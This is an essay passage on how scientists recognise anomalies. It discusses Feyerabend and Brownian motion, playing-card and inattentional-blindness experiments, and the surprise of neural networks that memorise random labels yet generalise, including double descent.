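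They acknowledge that retrorecognition is hard to document, because a historian has to show that people failed to find something strange, and people rarely write that down. They also acknowledge that anomalies form a continuum. At one end is the position of the planets at opposition, which initially worried nobody. At the other is the discovery, in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory, that alpha particles fired at atoms sometimes bounced backward, which physicists soon saw ruled out the existing model of the atom. Many cases fall in between. Isaac Newton was perplexed by the equality of inertial and gravitational mass and tested it with pendulums, and Alfred Wegener used the fit of the continents to argue for continental drift in 1912. Chemists quarrelled about weight gain on burning before Lavoisier had an alternative to phlogiston. The early sightings of double descent, a second fall in a model's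 prediction errors as the model grows, perhaps belong in the middle too.

Lightman and Gingerich's evidence also has a selection problem, because they chose five coincidences that later theories explained. The Sun and the Moon look almost the same size from Earth, though no theory requires it. Astronomers call this a coincidence, and they would waste their time if they treated every such coincidence as a flaw in their theories. Scientists could not know in advance which coincidences later theories would explain, so ignoring these five was not necessarily a mistake.

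### Feyerabend's stronger thesis

Lightman and Gingerich claim only that scientists sometimes recognise an anomaly late. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962) that scientists sometimes could not have established earlier that a fact conflicted with a theory, because the evidence against the theory becomes available only with the help of a rival theory.

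Feyerabend developed the argument in *Against Method* (1975). He thought most philosophers who wrote about testing took for granted what he called the *autonomy principle*, that the facts relevant to a theory are available whether or not anyone considers alternatives to it. If that is true, inventing alternatives before a theory is in trouble wastes time that scientists could spend collecting facts. Feyerabend replied that there are "facts which cannot be unearthed except with the help of alternatives". A community that excludes rival theories therefore misses some of the evidence that could show its own theory is wrong.

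His main example is Brownian motion, the irregular jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. The botanist Robert Brown discovered it in 1827. Brown thought the particles were alive until he saw inorganic ones move the same way, including some in a drop of water that had been trapped in quartz for millions of years.

The theory in danger was the second law of thermodynamics. In its classical form, the law states that no process can ever take heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn it into work with no other effect. Physicists call an engine that could do this a perpetual motion machine of the second kind. It would not create energy, but it could drive a ship without fuel by drawing heat from the sea.

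A Brownian particle is a tiny machine that turns the heat of the surrounding water into work. It may rise even though it is denser than water, which takes work, and it keeps moving for as long as anyone watches, although friction with the water should stop it almost immediately. According to the kinetic theory, heat is the motion of molecules, which strike a small particle unevenly from different sides.

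Feyerabend asked whether someone who knew only classical thermodynamics could have discovered that Brownian motion conflicts with the second law, and he divided this into two questions. The first was whether such a person could have discovered that the motion was relevant to the law. He answered that we do not know, but guessed that physicists would have gone on regarding it as an oddity. The second was whether they could have shown that the motion refuted the law. He answered that they could not, because they would have needed two measurements.

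Researchers could not measure the particle's exact motion, which they needed to calculate its change in kinetic energy and the work it did against the water. Nor could they measure the heat the water lost, to show that it balanced the energy the particle gained. At room temperature the average kinetic energy of a particle is about 6 × 10^−21 joules. Taking that much heat from a cubic millimetre of water would cool it by about 1.5 billionths of a billionth of a degree.

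### Measuring the right quantity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996), in *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*, describes how experimenters attempted the first measurement by following particles under the microscope and calculating their speed. The particles changed direction too quickly to follow, so the experimenters recorded a path much shorter than the real one. The kinetic energies they calculated were about 100,000 times too small, which seemed to count against the kinetic theory.

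In 1905 Albert Einstein showed that they should measure something else. Marian von Smoluchowski reached the same theory independently. If molecular collisions cause the motion, the distance a particle ends up from its starting point along a given line follows a normal curve centred on zero, with

*variance = 2Dt*

Here *t* is the time elapsed and *D* is a constant that depends on the temperature and on the friction between the particle and the liquid. A typical displacement is the square root of the variance, so it grows with the square root of the time. A particle that typically moves 1 micrometre in a second moves about 0.1 micrometres in a hundredth of a second. Its apparent speed is 1 micrometre per second over the longer interval and 10 over the shorter one, and it keeps rising as the interval shrinks. This explained why the earlier measurements had given very different results.

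Einstein's theory also helped to answer the botanist Karl Nägeli's old objection that molecules could move a particle visibly only if they pushed it in a coordinated way. Random pushes do not cancel exactly. After a million equal steps, each randomly to the left or right, a particle is typically about a thousand steps from where it began.

Between 1908 and 1911 the French physicist Jean Perrin prepared grains of very uniform size, recorded their displacements, and found that they fitted Einstein's prediction for Brownian motion. Wilhelm Ostwald, a chemist who had long opposed atomic theory, said in 1909 that he was convinced. The second law of thermodynamics still held, but as a statistical law that is practically never broken for large objects.

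Feyerabend's account fits this history well. The observation was almost eighty years old, and experimenters learned what to measure from a rival theory. But Mayo notes that understanding why the speed measurements failed did not require Einstein's theory. Lord Kelvin had made the relevant mathematical point in 1854 about signals in the planned Atlantic telegraph cable, but researchers studying Brownian motion had apparently missed it.

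### Laymon's criticism and the replies

In *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, Laymon (1977) argued that Feyerabend was wrong about his own example. According to Laymon, scientists did not need an alternative theory to justify a description of Brownian motion that directly refuted thermodynamics, and at the time they had not thought they needed one.

Sirtes and Oberheim, in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, report that Laymon based this on experiments that the French physicist Louis Gouy published from 1888 onward. Gouy looked for an outside cause of the motion and found none. The particles moved just as much at night in the country, on a firmly fixed support, as on a table shaken by traffic. If nothing outside supplies the energy and the motion never stops, the energy must come from the heat of the liquid. This argument infers the energy source by eliminating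 the others, so it needs neither of Feyerabend's impossible measurements.

Gouy concluded that the motion conflicted with the second law, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré took up the idea. In a 1904 lecture, a year before Einstein's paper, Poincaré said that we now see heat turning into motion before our eyes, which is "the contrary of the principle of Carnot", another name for the second law. So at least two people recognised the anomaly before Einstein's prediction.

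Feyerabend's defenders have two answers. Couvalis (1988), in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*, argues that the law was not refuted until experiments confirmed the kinetic theory's predictions, and could not have been refuted without the success of some rival theory. The other answer is that Gouy could rule out only the energy sources he knew about. Sirtes and Oberheim point out that Gouy published his first results before anyone knew of X-rays, so an undiscovered source was a real possibility.

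Sirtes and Oberheim add that Gouy was a fervent atomist. Sixty years after Brown's work, when James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann had already developed the kinetic theory of gases, he suggested that Brownian motion violated the second law. In their view, he trusted that he had ruled out other causes because he already believed in the rival theory. Scientists who did not believe in it generally preferred Sigmund Exner's explanation, that small currents in the liquid moved the particles. Poincaré was cautious too, and ended his lecture by saying that there was no proof yet that the old principles would have to change.

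Couvalis sets a very high standard. Almost any experimental argument could fail because of an unknown cause, including Röntgen's argument that his rays were new, and scientists still accept such arguments when alternatives have been thoroughly ruled out. Gouy's belief in atoms also damages Laymon's case less than it appears to. It may explain why Gouy thought of connecting a jiggling speck with the second law, but he did not mention atoms in the argument he then made, and an opponent of atomic theory could have checked every step.

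Laymon seems right that stating the conflict did not strictly require a rival theory, but Feyerabend is right that having one made a great practical difference. An unknown energy source might have kept the particles moving, but there was no reason for it to produce displacements with the variance Einstein had calculated. Laymon grants something like this when he says that a successful alternative can support the description of the facts that refutes the older theory.

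### What this does to Kuhn's claim

Sirtes and Oberheim use Brownian motion against Kuhn's statement that anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm. They argue that his account is incorrect if even one phenomenon could refute a paradigm only after a rival had appeared. This goes a little too far, because the second law was still part of the background. Gouy and Poincaré could see a violation because the law was supposed to hold without exception. If physicists had believed only that heat rarely turns into work on its own, the movement of a few small particles would not have contradicted that belief.

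But firm belief in the second law of thermodynamics did not lead anyone to Brownian motion. For decades researchers could not tell whether the motion was a problem for biology, chemistry or physics, and a physicist who was certain of the law had no reason to think it applied. Unlike the chemists who used the nitric oxide test, whose expectation misled them about the gas they were testing, nineteenth-century physicists had an expectation that was correct for everything they normally measured. They did not connect it with what they saw under the microscope. The kinetic theory connected the two by treating a suspended grain as a very large molecule.

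Kuhn's argument about precision therefore holds only for some facts. A sharper expectation reveals more anomalies among facts that scientists already know it covers, but not among facts they have not connected with it, such as Brownian motion before Gouy, or facts the theory has been adjusted to fit, such as the planets' closeness at opposition. Astronomers could have measured the position of Mars ten times more accurately without finding anything odd about Ptolemy's assumption.

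## Experiments on noticing the unexpected

Historians cannot repeat the events of 1895 with a physicist who had less confidence in his black card. Psychologists can come closer, because they control what their subjects see and, to some extent, what their subjects expect. Their experiments did not all change the same thing, though people often cite them together as proof that we see what we expect to see. Some changed whether an object matched people's beliefs about such objects, for instance by painting a spade red. Someone who believes that spades are black may misread a red one while looking straight at it. Other experiments left beliefs alone and gave people a task that drew their attention to one part of a scene. A person busy counting hearts, for example, may take in nothing about the spades, whatever she believes about them. Kuhn's argument concerns beliefs, so experiments on distraction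 bear on it only indirectly.

### The trick playing cards

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe using a tachistoscope, a device that displays a picture for a set fraction of a second. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. The experimenters changed the colours with poster paint, and repainted the normal red cards too so that students could not identify the altered cards by their shade.

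The experimenters showed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second. After every exposure the student reported what they saw, and two correct answers in a row counted as recognition. A student who never got a card right saw it 51 times.

On average, students needed to see a normal card for 28 milliseconds to recognise it, and a trick card for 114. They recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise about one in ten trick cards after a second.

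Bruner and Postman sorted the reactions to trick cards into four kinds. The most common was *dominance*, in which the student confidently reported an ordinary card. Shown a red six of spades, some students went by the suit and called it the six of spades, and others went by the colour and called it the six of hearts. All but one of the 28 students showed dominance at some point. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

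In a *compromise*, the student saw a colour between the expected one and the real one. Red spades and clubs looked purple, brown, rusty black, or black in a red light. Half the students reported such colours for red trick cards, but only 15 percent did for normal red cards, which had the same paint.

*Disruption* was rarer. Sixteen students at some point could not make sense of a trick card at all, and one, after 300 milliseconds, was no longer sure what a spade looked like. No normal card had this effect. The fourth reaction was correct *recognition*, which students often reached after feeling for a while that something was wrong without knowing what.

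Six students first noticed that the symbols were upside down. Hearts in the top row of a card point down, and spades point up. A student who mistook black hearts for spades therefore expected the top row to point up, but it pointed down. Four of the six went on to identify their cards, and two never did. The student's false belief led to a prediction precise enough to reveal the mistake. Kuhn thought a detailed theory makes its own failures visible in the same way.

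Students recognised trick cards much faster after seeing other trick cards. They needed 360 milliseconds when a trick card came first, 230 after one earlier trick card, and 84 after two or three. After one or more normal cards they needed 420 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from 360. Bruner and Postman admitted that their design mixed up two possible causes, practice with the apparatus and readiness for odd cards. They favoured readiness because practice on normal cards had not helped students recognise trick cards.

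These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall average of 114 milliseconds. Every student saw a first trick card, and even if each had then seen three more, the mean would be about 190. Perhaps 114 is a median, or leaves out the cards that students never recognised. Either way, the usual summary that trick cards took four times as long probably understates the delay for someone who had never seen one.

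### Resistance, or a sensible guess?

Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist recognising the unexpected, but a more ordinary explanation accounts for at least part of the delay. The suit of a normal card determines its colour, so a student who has glimpsed only the shape of a heart can correctly infer that it is red. On a trick card that inference is wrong, and the student has to see shape and colour separately, which takes longer even for someone who doesn't resist the unexpected. This explanation would also mean that the students recognised normal cards so quickly partly because of their expectations.

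John Horner and San Tung re-examined the experiment in 2011. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists their study as the only replication and records its outcome as mixed. It quotes their view that the findings are "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities".

In their 1949 experiment, Bruner and Postman varied whether a playing card fitted people's expectations and kept the task the same. All the participants were familiar with playing cards, so the experiment could not show that expectations make anomalies harder to recognise overall. Someone unfamiliar with cards might have reported a red spade sooner than the Harvard students did, but would have had no reason to think it strange.

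Kuhn used the cards to illustrate how expectation suppresses novelty at first, and the students do resemble Priestley when he was sure that his new gas was common air. Like scientists, the students could in a sense look again, up to 51 times, though a few merely repeated the same mistake. But they could not pick the card up, lay it beside an ordinary spade, or ask a friend. Priestley and Röntgen could devise new checks, each with its own prediction, which gave them more chances to find out that an idea was wrong.

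The experimenters also knew what was on each card, whereas nobody can tell a scientist which of many odd observations are real. If spades looked red only because of smudges or bad lighting, reporting a black one would usually be correct. The analogy therefore supports only the modest conclusion that expectations can for a while change what an honest and attentive person reports, and that meeting one exception makes the next easier to recognise. We learn little from the cards about how long a false belief would survive in a laboratory where people can design new tests of it.

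### A gorilla in the lungs

In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published an experiment in which viewers watch a film of people passing basketballs and count the passes made by the team in white. Partway through, someone in a gorilla suit walks in, beats their chest and leaves. Yanai and Lercher (2020) report in *A hypothesis is a liability* that about half the viewers miss the gorilla, but hardly anyone does without the counting task. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, failing to notice something in full view because one's attention is elsewhere. In *Jurassic Mark*, Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021) cite an eye-tracking study in which people who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about as long as people who noticed it.

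Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, tested whether experts doing familiar work notice something unexpected. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous, and put a picture of a gorilla into the last case. The gorilla was 48 times the size of the average nodule, but 20 of the 24 radiologists did not see it.

*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pools this study with others and gives further details. Each radiologist scrolled through five stacks of images for about three minutes per stack. The gorilla measured 29 by 50 millimetres and appeared, at varying strength, on five of the 239 slices in the final stack. Four of the 24 radiologists saw it, compared with none of the 25 people without medical training who did the same search. The difference is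 small, and chance alone would produce one of this size about one time in twenty.

All the radiologists had the same task, so we cannot tell from their misses alone how much was due to the task and how much to their beliefs. But every radiologist is certain that lungs do not contain gorillas, and an expectation can hardly be firmer or more widely shared than that. Twenty of those in the study still missed the gorilla, because searching for nodules did not lead them to ask what else might be there. Physicists had been in a similar position with Brownian motion.

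A gorilla is also irrelevant to a radiologist's job, and experts might do better with something that matters in their field. Ekelund and colleagues looked into this by combining 14 samples with 1,153 people. On average 62 percent of novices and 56 percent of experts missed the unexpected thing. The odds of noticing it were 1.33 times as high for experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are compatible with a fair-sized advantage or a slight disadvantage. Whether the thing was relevant to the experts' field made no notable difference. The individual results point in both directions:

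| What people were not told to expect | Experts who noticed | Novices who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| A pistol on the dashboard during a traffic stop | 50 of 75 police officers | 42 of 100 trainees |
| An unguarded team-mate in a basketball game | 9 of 13 competitive players | 5 of 12 students |
| A disconnected oxygen supply during a resuscitation | 13 of 43 advanced providers | 11 of 56 with basic or no training |
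| A patient's head movements and a leaking catheter | 10 of 31 anaesthetists | 28 of 46 medical students |
| Diagnostic signs in a deteriorating patient | 10 of 21 experienced nurses | 16 of 19 newer nurses |

Ekelund and colleagues warn that the studies are few and small. Even so, the table gives some reason to doubt that detailed knowledge of a field is enough to make anomalies stand out, since the anaesthetists presumably knew better than the students how still a patient should lie.

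Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They see this as a sign of skill, since the analysts had learned to filter out details that do not help to match two prints. This filtering will also make analysts miss some unexpected details.

Whether people notice an unexpected object also depends on how it moves. A team at New York University suspected that viewers missed the gorilla in the 1999 film because it was too slow. They remade the film with a gorilla that moved faster and more like an animal, and viewers found it easier to notice, according to The Medical Republic's *Actually, you probably would see that gorilla*.

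### A gorilla in the data

The biologists Yanai and Lercher wanted to know whether a scientific hypothesis distracts people as counting passes does. They invented a dataset that gave the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day, with men and women in separate files. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla. One group of students was asked to test three hypotheses: that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that steps and body mass index were negatively correlated in women, and that they were positively correlated in men. These students were also asked whether they could conclude anything else. The other group was asked only what they concluded from the data.

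Among the 33 students who completed the exercise, those without hypotheses were more likely to find the gorilla, with an odds ratio of 4.8 and a P value of 0.034. Yanai and Lercher write that these students were almost five times more likely to find it, but an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. Both published figures can be reproduced if 9 of 14 students without hypotheses and 5 of 19 with them found the gorilla. On those counts, the rates were 64 percent without hypotheses and 26 percent with them, a ratio of about two and a half. The result is also fragile, since the same one-sided test would give a P value of about 0.08 if one fewer student without a hypothesis had found the gorilla.

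Another eleven students never attempted the exercise or gave up early. Students with hypotheses had about twice the odds of doing so, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the exercise put off some kinds of student more than others, the remaining groups may have differed in more than their instructions.

The students had no reason to believe the three hypotheses, so Yanai and Lercher varied the students' task, not their expectations about the data. They also varied the amount of work. A student with three tests to run can feel finished after running them, and none of the tests required a plot. Attributing the result to the hypotheses themselves would require a third group with three tasks that involved no hypothesis, such as reporting the averages and the range.

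Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The nearest later test is the experiment by Boger and colleagues, in which people watched quick series of seven scatterplots containing blue crosses, blue circles and green circles. In one condition they had to judge whether the crosses more often formed a forward slash or a backslash. In the other they watched the same plots for "anything unusual". In two of the five series, the green circles in one plot formed a dinosaur.

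With one second per plot, 14 of 15 people who were judging slashes missed the dinosaur, against 5 of 20 who were just watching. With two and a half seconds, 11 of 18 missed it, against 2 of 19. At the end, the experimenters asked about a gorilla that had never appeared, and some people claimed to have seen it. The gap between the groups remains large if we discount everyone who reported something that was not there. With one second per plot, none of the 15 people judging slashes then count as having found the dinosaur, against 14 of the 20 watchers. With two and a half seconds, 5 of 18 do, against 12 of 19.

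This is better evidence than the gorilla dataset that a narrow task makes people miss patterns, because everyone saw the same pictures for the same time and nobody had to decide whether to draw a plot. But telling people to watch for anything unusual removes the distracting task and also suggests that something unusual may be coming, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the task.

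### Is a hypothesis a liability?

Yanai and Lercher concluded that scientists should often explore a rich dataset without a hypothesis. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, replied that this is impossible. In their view, any look at data starts from some expectation about what might be interesting, which they call a *proto-hypothesis*, and even a statistical tool contains assumptions about what matters. As an example from physics, they cite gravitational waves, which researchers detected in 2015 with instruments they would never have built without a theory of what to look for.

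They also criticised the experiment itself. They compared the experimenter to a magician who hides something, directs people's attention elsewhere, and then reveals what they missed, although people always miss an indefinite number of things. Radiologists told to look for an animal would presumably find it. A scientist has to recognise something new, but everyone already knows what a gorilla looks like, so finding one in health data is no more a discovery than seeing a gorilla-shaped cloud is for a meteorologist.

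In *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021), Yanai and Lercher replied that their critics had used the word "hypothesis" so broadly that it covered all thought. In ordinary scientific usage, a hypothesis is an idea that someone sets out to test. Researchers bring a great deal of background knowledge to a dataset and need it to recognise anything unexpected, but they can explore the data without testing a particular idea. The experiment was meant to test whether hypotheses distract, so the distraction was not a flaw in the design. The gorilla served only to show which students had plotted their data.

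Yanai and Lercher have the stronger argument about the experiment, because the shape was relevant to the students' assignment. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a statistical commentary on the study, points out that the shape invalidates any correlation analysis, and two of the three hypotheses were about correlations. A student who reported a correlation without plotting the data had missed a good reason to distrust the answer. But Felin and colleagues are right that recognising a gorilla requires much less of a person than recognising a new kind of ray.

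The dispute about whether hypotheses are necessary is largely about what counts as a hypothesis. If every expectation counts, nobody can observe without one, but that does not tell us whether students should start by testing three particular claims. The word "paradigm" raised the same problem in the case of X-rays. Both sides accept that a researcher needs some idea of what is normal to notice an anomaly.

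Yanai and Lercher also argued with their critics over a real discovery, in which one of the critics, the physiologist Denis Noble, had taken part. In 1979 researchers found an electrical current in the heart that behaved so strangely that they nicknamed it "funny". Yanai and Lercher said the surprise came from the data, since the team had only background knowledge of what heart currents normally look like and had not set out to test it. Felin and colleagues gave a different account in *Data bias* (2021). The team had been extending a 1975 model of heart rhythm to the heart's natural pacemaker. They found a channel that opened and closed almost exactly as the model predicted, and over the right range of voltages. But when they made the inside of the cell more negative, the current did not reverse direction as expected. Many channels in living cells behave like that, so the current was odd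 only in comparison with the model.

Noble took part in the dispute, but he was also in a good position to know what his colleagues had expected. In his account, which is close to Kuhn's argument, the model was right about so much that one discrepancy stood out. It turned out that researchers had mistaken a sodium current for a potassium current.

### Same plot, different beliefs

In a later experiment, reported in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions* (2021), Yanai and Lercher did compare people with different beliefs. They first asked 171 computer science students what correlation they expected between wealth and happiness; 119 expected a positive one and 52 a negative one. All the students then saw the same invented plot, with points coloured by age group, and answered whether the data suggested that wealth leads to happiness.

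Across the whole plot, richer people were less happy, but within each age group richer people were happier, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Yanai and Lercher consider "yes" the better answer, because age could explain the overall decline. Of the students who had expected a positive correlation, 35 percent (42 of 119) said yes, compared with 13 percent (7 of 52) of those who had expected a negative one.

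Everyone in this study had the same task, so it isolates the effect of beliefs about the object better than the gorilla studies do. But Yanai and Lercher did not assign the beliefs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A student might also have answered from general opinion without studying the plot closely.

Of the 119 students who expected a positive correlation, 77 still answered no, presumably because the overall decline was easy to see. Expectation seems to have mattered for the trend within the age groups, which took more work to find. Students who expected wealth to bring happiness had a reason to look again when the points sloped the wrong way, and some of them then found that trend. Students who expected the opposite saw what they had predicted and had no reason to keep looking.

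### Scientists at work

Experiments with students and hidden animals don't show how researchers respond to odd results of their own. Clark Chinn and William Brewer, in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (1993), listed seven ways in which scientists and science students respond to data that conflict with a theory they hold. The histories of oxygen, X-rays and Brownian motion include examples of all seven responses.

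| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Most early chemists did not worry that lead gains weight when it turns to calx |
| Reject the data | Some scientists took the first reports of X-rays for a practical joke |
| Place the data outside the theory's scope | Physicists did not think of Brownian motion as a matter for thermodynamics |
| Put the data aside for later | Goodspeed filed his strange negative with other odd plates |
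| Reinterpret the data | Exner attributed Brownian motion to small currents in the liquid |
| Change a minor part of the theory | Chardenon supposed that phlogiston is naturally light |
| Change the theory | Lavoisier gave up phlogiston |

Only the last response requires people to give up their central beliefs, which fits Kuhn's picture of scientists as tenacious. But most of the listed responses come from people who already know there is a conflict. A student who sees a red spade as a black one doesn't notice a conflict, and so has nothing to reject or explain away.

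Working scientists seem to recognise anomalies quite often. For *How Scientists Really Reason* (1995), the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year with four molecular biology laboratories and recorded their meetings. More than half of the results he followed were unexpected. The biologists usually blamed their methods first and repeated the experiment with changes. If the odd result persisted, or similar ones appeared, they began to look for a new explanation, often after colleagues questioned them at a meeting. This resembles Röntgen's behaviour more than that of the student who gave the same wrong answer 44 times. A biologist who runs an experiment with controls has usually predicted the outcome of each condition, so a departure is hard to overlook. However, Dunbar could count only the surprises that somebody noticed.

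People's goals also affect what they learn from a surprise. In a 1993 experiment, Dunbar gave students a simulated genetics laboratory. The students started with much the same hypothesis about how genes are controlled, and the results did not support it. Those who kept looking for evidence for it generally failed to find the real mechanism, while those who tried to explain the unexpected results tended to succeed.

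Susan Trickett, Gregory Trafton and Christian Schunn observed physicists and meteorologists at work to see how experts follow up an anomaly (*How Do Scientists Respond to Anomalies?*, 2009). The physicists tended to run a mental simulation, working out what would happen if a proposed explanation were true. Experienced meteorologists mentally altered the image in front of them, and novice meteorologists compared one image with another. Running a simulation gives a physicist a new prediction to check against the data. The students in the card experiment could get such a prediction only by luck, from the direction a spade points.

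## Neural networks that memorise noise and still predict well

Machine learning researchers long expected that a model too flexible for its data would fit the noise and predict new data poorly. Textbooks drew this expectation as a curve, and theorems partly supported it. In the 2010s, large neural networks departed from the curve, and researchers still disagree about whether this was an anomaly or something that existing theory could already explain.

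### The textbook curve

A neural network calculates an answer from an input, such as a photograph, using adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A program trains the network by repeatedly changing the parameters to reduce its mistakes on examples with known answers, called *labels*. The *training error* measures the mistakes that remain on those examples, and the *test error* measures mistakes on new examples from the same source. A model with a low test error *generalises* well.

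A model *overfits* when it learns accidents of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. Suppose ten measurements lie roughly along a straight line. A straight line misses most of them slightly but predicts an eleventh quite well. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through all ten, but it usually has to swing wildly between them. Textbooks taught that models in general overfit as they gain parameters: error on the training examples keeps falling, but error on new examples falls and then rises, in a U shape. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a standard textbook in which Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman warn that a model with no training error has overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly".

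Statistical learning theory gives this warning some support. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, illustrate the theory with a shopper who plots mangoes on a chart by colour and softness and tries to separate good from bad with a straight line. A line can separate any three mangoes that do not lie in a row, whichever of them are labelled good, but with any four mangoes there is at least one labelling that no line can separate. The VC dimension of a class of models, a measure of its *capacity*, is the largest number of examples that the class can separate in every possible way. If the capacity is finite and the sample large enough, the training error is very probably close to the true error for every model in the class at once. The smaller the capacity, the stronger this guarantee.

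The theorem does not guarantee that a high-capacity model will do well on photographs, but it does not imply that the model will do badly either. The rising half of the U was therefore a rule of thumb, which people held more firmly than the mathematics justified.

### Photographs with random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested the usual explanations of why networks generalise. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, in ten classes such as ships, frogs and cats. They replaced every training label with a class picked at random, so a ship might be labelled a frog, and trained standard networks without changing any settings. The labels now had nothing to do with the pictures, so a network could get them right only by memorising them.

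Zhang and colleagues wrote that they had expected training to fail, or at least to slow down substantially. "To our surprise", they reported, training was largely unaffected, and took longer only by a small constant factor. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each network classified correctly. With the true labels, all four networks reached 100 percent on the training photographs.

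| Network | Parameters | True labels: new photographs | Random labels: training photographs | Random labels: new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on new photographs than guessing, which would get 10 percent right. With the true labels, the Inception network classified almost 86 percent of new photographs correctly, even though it could also memorise 50,000 random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, performance on new photographs declined steadily as the share grew. The networks evidently learned from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones. On ImageNet,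 a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2 percent of the random labels.

The experiment caused trouble for theory because it changed only the labels. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity both depend on the class of models. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit labels chosen by coin flips, and for these networks it should be close to its maximum of 1, which gives a useless bound on the error. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the result, but it is a property of the training algorithm and does not depend on the labels. All three measures are the same for the network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels, so they cannot explain why the first misclassifies about 14 percent of new photographs and the second about 90 percent.

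Zhang and colleagues could not explain the good predictions by *regularisation* either, meaning devices that discourage a model from fitting accidental patterns. The Inception network got 89.05 percent of new photographs right with two such devices, a penalty on large parameters and training on randomly cropped pictures. Without them it still got 85.75 percent right. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labels for *n* examples of *d* numbers each. For 50,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, that comes to 103,072 parameters, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

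People who built networks already knew that the textbook warning was unreliable. Belkin and colleagues mention a common recommendation to make a network large enough to fit its training data effortlessly. But someone who saw a large network do well could still conclude that it had less effective capacity than its parameter count suggested. The random labels ruled out that explanation, because a network that did well due to limited capacity should have failed to memorise noise, and the network memorised it anyway. Zhang and colleagues had turned a loose expectation into a definite prediction about one experiment, much as Röntgen had done by covering his tube.

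### The second descent

Belkin and colleagues investigated what happens to the U-shaped curve when a model keeps growing after it fits its training data exactly. They called the size at which it first fits the data exactly the *interpolation threshold*. In one experiment, they trained models on 10,000 handwritten digits, varying the number of fixed random features and adjusting only the weights on those features. As the number of features grew, the test error fell and then rose, as in the textbook curve, until at 10,000 features the model could no longer classify new digits at all. With more features, the error fell again and ended below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern *double descent*.

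They found it in small neural networks too. With 4,000 images of digits and one output for each of the ten digits, the threshold was about 40,000 parameters, which a network with a single hidden layer reaches at around 50 hidden units. Random forests and boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees, produced similar curves.

Belkin and colleagues explained the peak by how many ways the model can fit the data. At the threshold, the model has barely enough parameters to fit every example, so its curve has to be distorted to fit the noise. Well past the threshold, many settings fit perfectly, and training can find one with small weights, which usually gives a smoother curve. They illustrated this with ten data points. A model with 40 random features passed through all ten with weights of total size 695. With 4,000 features the solution was simpler, with weights of total size only 159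 and a visibly smoother curve.

### A worked example

Double descent also occurs in linear regression, where Hastie, Montanari and colleagues derived it in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). (Hastie also co-wrote the textbook with the warning.) In their simplest case, each data point has independent features and an outcome, which is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The researcher estimates the weights by least squares. If many sets of weights fit the data exactly, she takes the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

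Let *g* be the number of parameters per data point, *signal* the sum of the squared true weights, and *noise* the variance of the random noise. The excess error is the average squared error on new data beyond what the noise in the new outcomes makes unavoidable. For large samples it approaches

*excess error = noise × g / (1 − g)*, if *g* is below 1

*excess error = signal × (1 − 1/g) + noise / (g − 1)*, if *g* is above 1

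Below the threshold, all of the excess comes from noise in the training data, which the estimate averages out less and less well as *g* approaches 1. Above it, the data points are too few to cover every direction in which the features can vary. The estimate captures only a fraction 1/*g* of the signal and misses the rest. But the noise now spreads over more weights, and its effect shrinks. If signal and noise are both 1, the formulas give these values:

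| Parameters per data point | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.08 |

The table also shows that, with the number of parameters fixed, more data can make predictions worse near the threshold. A researcher who fits a model with 100 parameters to 25 data points has an excess error of 1.08. With 91 data points, her error rises to about 10, and it does not fall to 1 until she has 200.

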